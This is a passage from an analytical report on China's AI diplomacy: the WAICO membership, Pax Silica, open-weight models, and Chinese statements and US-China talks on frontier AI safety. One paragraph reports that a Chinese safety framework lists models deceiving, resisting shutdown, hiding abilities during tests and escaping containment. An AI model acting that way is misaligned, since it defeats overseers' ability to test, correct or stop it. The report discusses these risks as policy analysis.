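| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
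| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

That makes 37 countries. In November, according to Xinhua, Guo said that 38 had become founding members, but he did not name the additional one.

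This list contradicts several descriptions of WAICO. Chatham House calls all 29 original signatories countries of the Global South, and gives Russia as one example. Russia, Belarus and Serbia are not part of the Global South in the usual sense, and Russia presumably had reasons for joining other than the seminars. Ten of the 29 were African, although anonymous participants in the Brookings discussion saw "few African participants". According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, deputy prime ministers signed for Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, and Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for the economy, yet the Brookings participants also thought there were few high-level signatories. That complaint fits the second group better, since diplomats in China signed for six of its eight countries.

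The participants were right that no Western government joined. The absences among developing countries matter more for China's strategy. India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Mexico are not among the 37 members. Many governments attended the conference without signing. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations there. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half the world's population. Adding up national populations gives closer to 40%, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

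Even so, the signatories extend beyond China's close allies. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Senegal and South Africa, which all have good reasons to stay on working terms with Washington.

### What WAICO can do

WAICO's Council takes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups, and membership is open to any state. SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO: capacity-building, matching suppliers of AI with customers, and supporting the UN's work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, adds harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Neither list includes inspecting companies or penalising members.

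Technical standards may matter most. If a dozen WAICO members wrote Chinese specifications into their public purchasing rules, Chinese firms would gain an advantage without any vote on principles. SESEC, which monitors such developments, calls it an open question whether WAICO will lead to pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

For now, WAICO is mostly an agreement. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The one-sentence decision, which Xinhua published in full, attached no conditions. Three days later Guo said that China was the first to ratify and described WAICO as still under preparation. Agreements like this usually take effect only once a set number of signatories have ratified them. In August Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, wrote in the institute's *China's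 World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that little was known about WAICO's funding or how it would function. The first budget will be worth reading closely, because a body that depends on its host for most of its money would probably follow its host's priorities, whatever its voting rules.

Fewer governments have backed China's programme when doing so required more commitment. More than 140 co-sponsored the 2024 resolution, at most 80 joined the Group of Friends, and 38 signed the WAICO agreement. Some of this drop is unsurprising, because many of the resolution's co-sponsors were never likely to join a Chinese-led body, and ratifying a treaty often takes a year or more. But the pattern would also fit if many governments like China's message and are less keen on its institutions.

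Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had neither explicitly endorsed China's AI diplomacy nor backed its new institutions. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization's statement was already a partial exception. The second half of his claim no longer holds, since more than thirty developing countries signed up to a Chinese institution in July. His broader point, that they do not share China's view of how a state should govern AI, still holds, since nothing known about the agreement requires them to adopt that view.

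Some Brookings participants called WAICO "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. That is fair on the evidence up to November, though it might soon change. Blablová sees WAICO as a framework for work that China was already doing country by country, and the older centres for Laos and BRICS support her view. In the same collection, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 judges China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful". But he also argues that WAICO can matter without replacing any other body. If it trains officials and brings governments together for long enough, China's approach will start to look normal, and members may carry it into more influential forums. This seems to be the most plausible route to influence, but it would take years, and it would be hard to tell whether China had influenced governments or they were doing what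 they already wanted to do.

### Kazakhstan joins both sides

Pax Silica is the closest thing to an American counterpart to WAICO. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, and it is based on a non-binding declaration. Ten partners, including Kazakhstan, joined at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24.

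Three weeks later Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister was in Shanghai to sign the WAICO agreement. The next day President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading international institution, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kazakhstan also has a place on a new UN-linked commission that brings together heads of state and technology executives. Of the ten that joined Pax Silica in June, only Kazakhstan is on WAICO's list.

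This hedging makes sense for Kazakhstan, which lies between Russia and China, has minerals that American supply chains need, and wants AI from whoever will provide it. Neither body made it choose, so its signature on the WAICO agreement is very weak evidence of which rules it would support. A dispute that forced it to choose, such as one over a UN text condemning export controls on chips, would be better evidence.

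The membership totals, 38 against 24, are also a poor measure of influence. Pax Silica's members include the European Union and the Netherlands, home of the company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and they control far more of the supply chain than WAICO's members do. But several Brookings participants asked what Pax Silica offers, as people also ask about WAICO. Pax Silica's first funding notice is for three planned agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, beginning with a pilot at Panama's ports. Many signatories also wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models, after the US government held back one of Anthropic's. Blablová thinks such reversals make China look like the steadier partner.

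### Open-weight models and the limits on sharing them

The Brookings discussion also included the suggestion that China has delivered more capacity-building through open-weight models than through diplomacy. Download figures lend this some support. Chatham House cites a South China Morning Post figure of nearly one billion cumulative downloads for Alibaba's Qwen models. Downloads can greatly overstate the number of users, because one company's servers may fetch the same model hundreds of times. But even if users number only a tiny fraction of downloads, Qwen has reached far more people than China's workshops have.

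How much a poor country gains from a freely downloadable model depends partly on the model's size. Small models run on a laptop. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and even when heavily compressed to half a byte each, the weights alone would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. A ministry in Lusaka could download it for free and still have no machine able to run it. In practice, the ministry would rent access from a cloud provider, and the choice of provider would then matter more than the model's licence.

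It is much less clear whether popularity turns into political influence. People choose these models because they are cheap and good, and firms in countries friendly to the United States use them too. Blablová expects norms to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. The Ugandan chatbot that kept Beijing's preferred accounts of China shows how that could happen, though its effect is on what users read rather than on how Uganda votes. A convincing test would compare governments' positions at the UN before and after Chinese models became common in their countries, and account for which governments were already close to China.

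China's offer of open models could also shrink, because companies that cannot make money from their best models may stop giving them away. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in the CEIAS collection that open weights prevent Chinese developers from charging a lasting premium, while fierce competition reduces their margins. The Brookings participants had noticed that commercial pressure was moving Chinese firms towards a more "hybrid" openness, with staged releases.

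The state may push in the same direction. Besides the reported talks on limiting foreign downloads, Chatham House mentions possible restrictions on sending key training data abroad. Neither is a rule yet. Beijing set a precedent in 2020 when it added recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export licence, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. If China limited access to model weights, it would be awkward for it to keep complaining about American chip controls.

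Chinese AI models that foreign governments can download would give China only limited leverage over those governments. If China cut off access, a government that had built its services on Qwen could keep running the version it had already downloaded, since nobody can recall a file from someone else's servers. It would miss out only on better versions, and could look for another supplier.

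## Where the risks of the most advanced AI fit in China's diplomacy

Nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded. This limits China's leverage, because a ministry could keep a useful model, and it is also a safety problem, because a criminal group could just as easily keep a dangerous one. Frontier safety is work on severe risks from the most capable models, including large-scale misuse and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Chinese diplomats have raised both risks since 2023. Analysts disagree about whether China really wants to reduce them, raises them to win American concessions, or treats them as an afterthought.

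### What Chinese officials have said about losing control

Chinese diplomats began to warn about losing control of AI three years before Xi Jinping mentioned the risk in a public speech on AI. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that collects Chinese statements in favour of cooperation. MIRI is an American non-profit that wants governments to agree to halt the development of AI far more capable than people.

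Zhang's stop button resembles a request in China's 2021 paper on weapons that people be able to suspend military AI at any time. In October 2023 the foreign ministry extended the idea to AI in general with its Global AI Governance Initiative, in which it asked developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control and proposed tests graded by level of risk.

In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum in Davos of a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. He blamed reckless competition among countries and proposed rules made under the UN. His warning fits China's complaints about American policy and fear of the technology equally well. The safety point in the Global AI Governance Action Plan, six months later, was more practical. It called for risk testing, sharing information about threats and emergency response, but it did not name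 any capability that should make a developer stop.

At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also wanted laws, technical monitoring and early-warning systems. Rebecca Arcesati, writing in DigiChina's forum on the conference, calls this his first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. He had raised the danger at a closed Politburo session in January, but was speaking of future technologies in general. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted the subject's prominence. Safety used to come at the end of leaders' remarks on AI, or in a brief list with other topics.

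Xi also distinguished "inherent and secondary risks". Roughly, inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as a flaw that makes a model behave unpredictably, and secondary risks follow from its use, such as fraud or lost jobs. Arcesati thinks the distinction could mean that Xi worries about flaws in how models are designed, but she doubts that China's leaders are concerned about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. "Controllability" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay published in the Communist Party's main theory journal the day before the speech seemed to use the idea of human control in a wider sense that included preserving people's judgment and power. A government could care about all of these without worrying that a model might deceive the people testing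 it.

Some Chinese experts worry about the risks of the most advanced AI. In September 2026, China's main standards committee for cybersecurity and AI published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to MIRI, the committee sees a "self-accelerating trend" in AI's ability to improve itself and says that people should watch whether the technology could advance beyond human control. The framework lists disobedience and deception among the risks of models. It also covers industry reports of models resisting shutdown, hiding their abilities during tests and breaking out of the systems meant to contain them.

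These are alignment problems in the researchers' sense. The first version of the framework, in 2024, warned that AI might one day try to seize control from humans, while the new version discusses things that models have reportedly already done. The new version came out two months after Arcesati wrote. It is stronger evidence against her doubts about China's experts than against her doubts about its leaders, since a standards committee does not speak for Xi. Describing a danger is also much easier than making companies act on it, and the earlier versions were guidance, not law.

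The foreign ministry has answered questions about AI risk by pointing to the framework, but its own tone has been quite different from the framework's. In the month the framework came out, the ministry rejected calls from American AI companies to slow development and warned against "spreading panic", according to the Chinese news site Guancha's summary of an Axios report. China had reason to be suspicious, because a slowdown might leave it permanently in second place, and the Trump administration rejected the calls too. Still, if frontier safety were one of the ministry's main goals, it would probably have welcomed some part of them.

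### Bletchley and the safety association

China joined the first international summit on AI safety, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and signed its declaration alongside the United States. The signatories agreed that many risks from AI are international and that countries should address them together. China might easily have refused to take part in a process outside the UN run by a close American ally. But the declaration imposed no obligations, and a vice minister of science, not a diplomat, led the Chinese delegation.

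After Bletchley, Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, began work in February 2025, during an AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews, found that the association's main function was to represent China abroad. The association did not appear to be set up to test models itself, but several of its member institutions run tests, some for outputs that embarrass the government and others for severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a dangerous chemical.

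The association's leaders include Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who has warned of "existential risks" from AI. Singer and colleagues think that many of these experts are sincerely worried, but that the government backed them mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. Both could easily be true, and an organisation that Beijing supports for its image still gives worried scientists better access to officials.

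After the Shanghai conference of July 2025, the same three researchers reported in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. Seventeen Chinese companies had signed safety commitments in December 2024, but DeepSeek, one of the best known, was missing when the association reissued them in July. None of the Chinese companies that had made similar promises at the Seoul summit in 2024 had kept them, although compliance was patchy elsewhere too. The researchers were more impressed by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed member of the association, which had published a framework for managing frontier risks and used software from Britain's safety institute to test Chinese and foreign models for them.

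The association may have changed since then. MIRI's memo, updated in October 2026, cites the association's description of itself and its leaders' warnings, but no tests or rules. MIRI was looking for encouraging signs and had good reason to mention such work, so its absence from the memo is weak evidence that the association still mostly represents China abroad.

### Negotiations with Washington

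Talks with the United States are a more demanding test, because an agreement there might cost China something.

| Date | Meeting | Who led for China | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Government talks in Geneva | Yang Tao, a foreign ministry official | No agreement |
| November 2024 | Xi and Biden | Xi | Humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Xi and Trump in Beijing | Xi | New talks on AI safety |
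| September 2026 | Trade talks in New York | Vice Premier He Lifeng | First dialogue on AI within the trade talks |
| September 2026 | Xi and Trump in Washington | Xi | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Xi and Trump in Shenzhen | Xi | Support for "minimum guardrails", by Trump's account |

By American accounts, the Geneva talks went badly. Chris McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Washington sent technical experts to explain the greatest shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. McGuire led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, so he was well placed to know, but he also served in the administration that imposed those controls. China's readout of the meeting listed officials from the science, planning and industry ministries and the cyberspace regulator alongside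 the diplomats, so the delegation was broader than he suggests.

Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the Beijing summit in May 2026 revived the idea of AI safety talks. Four months later, He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the first of these talks during the eighth round of trade negotiations, in New York. China's commerce ministry announced the safety talks and said that follow-up would continue within the trade negotiations, according to National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper. The New York agenda also included rare earths, metals that China has used as leverage over American industry.

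This arrangement makes it easier for China to treat safety as something to trade. McGuire had advised against that, saying any dialogue should deal only with safety and leave out export controls. But the arrangement is poor evidence of China's motives, because Washington wanted it too. An American official told Axios it made sense for Bessent to lead because he was one of the two main people in charge of relations with China.

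Days later the two presidents agreed to a regular dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and China said "in November 2026". Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the two sides would share methods for testing models and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

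It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Xi and Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither China's readout nor Bessent's reported comments on his return mention a separate session. On 24 November the Chinese news site Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month. The leaders' conversation may have replaced the November round, or officials may have met without publicity.

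The two governments also gave different accounts of Shenzhen. Bessent said that Xi and Trump had agreed that humans should always be involved in AI's military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go well beyond the nuclear pledge of 2024. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no military agreement. It says Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI "always" under human control, a point he had already made in July.

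There is some reason to be cautious about the American version. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said in September that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's announcement, however, still called the technology AI. Trump also claimed less than Bessent did. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that he told NBC he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

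Three days before the summit, the US government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Beijing could have responded by refusing to discuss AI safety, but Xi raised the subject himself. This is slight evidence against the idea that China uses safety only as leverage. However, a sentence in a readout commits Beijing to very little, and the evidence would be much weaker if China did cancel or delay the November dialogue.

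### Outside the ministry and the UN

A foreign ministry official led the Chinese side in the talks in 2024, but a vice premier led it in September 2026, and the commerce ministry announced the result. If the trade team now handles the most consequential safety talks, the foreign ministry is promoting principles for governing AI while other officials negotiate over the most dangerous forms of the technology.

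The change could mean that Beijing now takes the subject more seriously, since a vice premier, unlike the foreign ministry, has the authority to commit other agencies. It could also mean that Beijing sees AI safety mainly as part of its economic bargain with Washington. The next few rounds should help show which, because officials who want to reduce the risks will need technical staff from both sides to meet between summits.

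The UN is a poor place to settle questions about the risks of the most advanced AI. The United States and China have most of the computing power for frontier AI, so an agreement between them would cover most of what matters in that area. Other governments care more about capacity-building, and China's foreign ministry needs their votes, so it has little reason to emphasize the risk of losing control of AI. This would explain why safety ranks low in the ministry's programme even if Chinese leaders were very worried about it.

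The ministry denies that anything has changed. Asked about the new dialogue in September, its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, gave the usual line that the UN should be the main channel, but added that China was also willing to talk to the Americans, according to the Russian agency Sputnik. In December another spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that China supported detailed discussion of AI safety at the UN and in other multilateral forums, National Business Daily reported. She also repeated Xi's call for better measures against loss of control.

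A channel for warning each other about incidents is compatible with this position. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 without asking the UN to run it. The position would be harder to defend if China and the United States then agreed on common tests for models, because these could become standards that other countries had no part in writing. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, a reporter asked the ministry about a declaration by the United States and nine other countries, and it objected to "closed and exclusive" circles in AI, according to Jiemian, a Chinese news site. An agreement between only China and the United States would include even fewer countries than that declaration.

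### The dispute over China's sincerity

McGuire argues that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. Writing before the May summit, he estimated that China was eight months behind the United States in AI and argued that its priority was to close that gap. He thinks China uses safety talks to seek access to American technology, so Washington should tighten chip controls until China has a stronger reason to bargain. Besides Geneva, he cites China's long resistance to arms control. Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages.

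Geneva was only one meeting, and a government can both resent the chip controls and fear the technology. The arms control record is better evidence because it is much longer, and China's reluctance to sign detailed texts on military AI is consistent with it. But McGuire also predicted that nuclear weapons were probably the only military capability in which both countries would give up the advantages of AI. If Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement correctly, that prediction may have failed within six months, though the promise is a weak test because it is undefined and appears only in the American account.

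MIRI is more hopeful and relies almost entirely on statements. Its list is useful but one-sided, because it leaves out the ministry's rejection of a slowdown and China's refusal to sign the military AI texts in Seoul and Spain. Several of the thirteen entries are general calls for a global framework. The last four concern individual scholars, and three of those feature Yi Zeng. They are good evidence of what Chinese scientists fear but weaker evidence of government policy. The safety framework is the most persuasive item, because Chinese developers are among its main readers and diplomats gain little from its technical detail.

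Lu's explanation lies between these two. She thinks Chinese leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while China's models lagged, and started to pay attention as the models neared the frontier. She leaves open whether the change is opportunistic, since a country that wants to lead and to sell its models abroad has to show that it shares other people's worries. For now, she says, China places only modest requirements on the models and concentrates on how people use them.

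The timing supports Lu's account, but Chinese officials may have been responding to evidence of deception and other bad behaviour by models, which was accumulating over the same period. China had also addressed these risks in 2023, while its models lagged, in Zhang's speech and the Bletchley declaration. Lu's account therefore better explains why the subject has become more prominent than why China first raised it.

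Lu's and McGuire's accounts also suggest different policies. McGuire wants to widen the American lead so that Beijing will fear American AI enough to negotiate. If Lu is right, Chinese leaders worry more about dangerous models when China is close to building one, so pushing China further behind might make them worry less. Both effects could exist, because fear of a rival's AI is different from fear of one's own. But only fear of China's own AI gives Beijing a reason to restrain Chinese companies whatever Washington does.

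Action at home that required sacrifice would be more informative than another speech. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. If those rules applied only to foreign downloads, Beijing's motive would still be unclear, since it might just want to keep its technology from leaking. The safety association's founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. If Beijing set such thresholds and made Chinese companies obey them at home while American chip controls remained in place, McGuire's view would be hard to defend.
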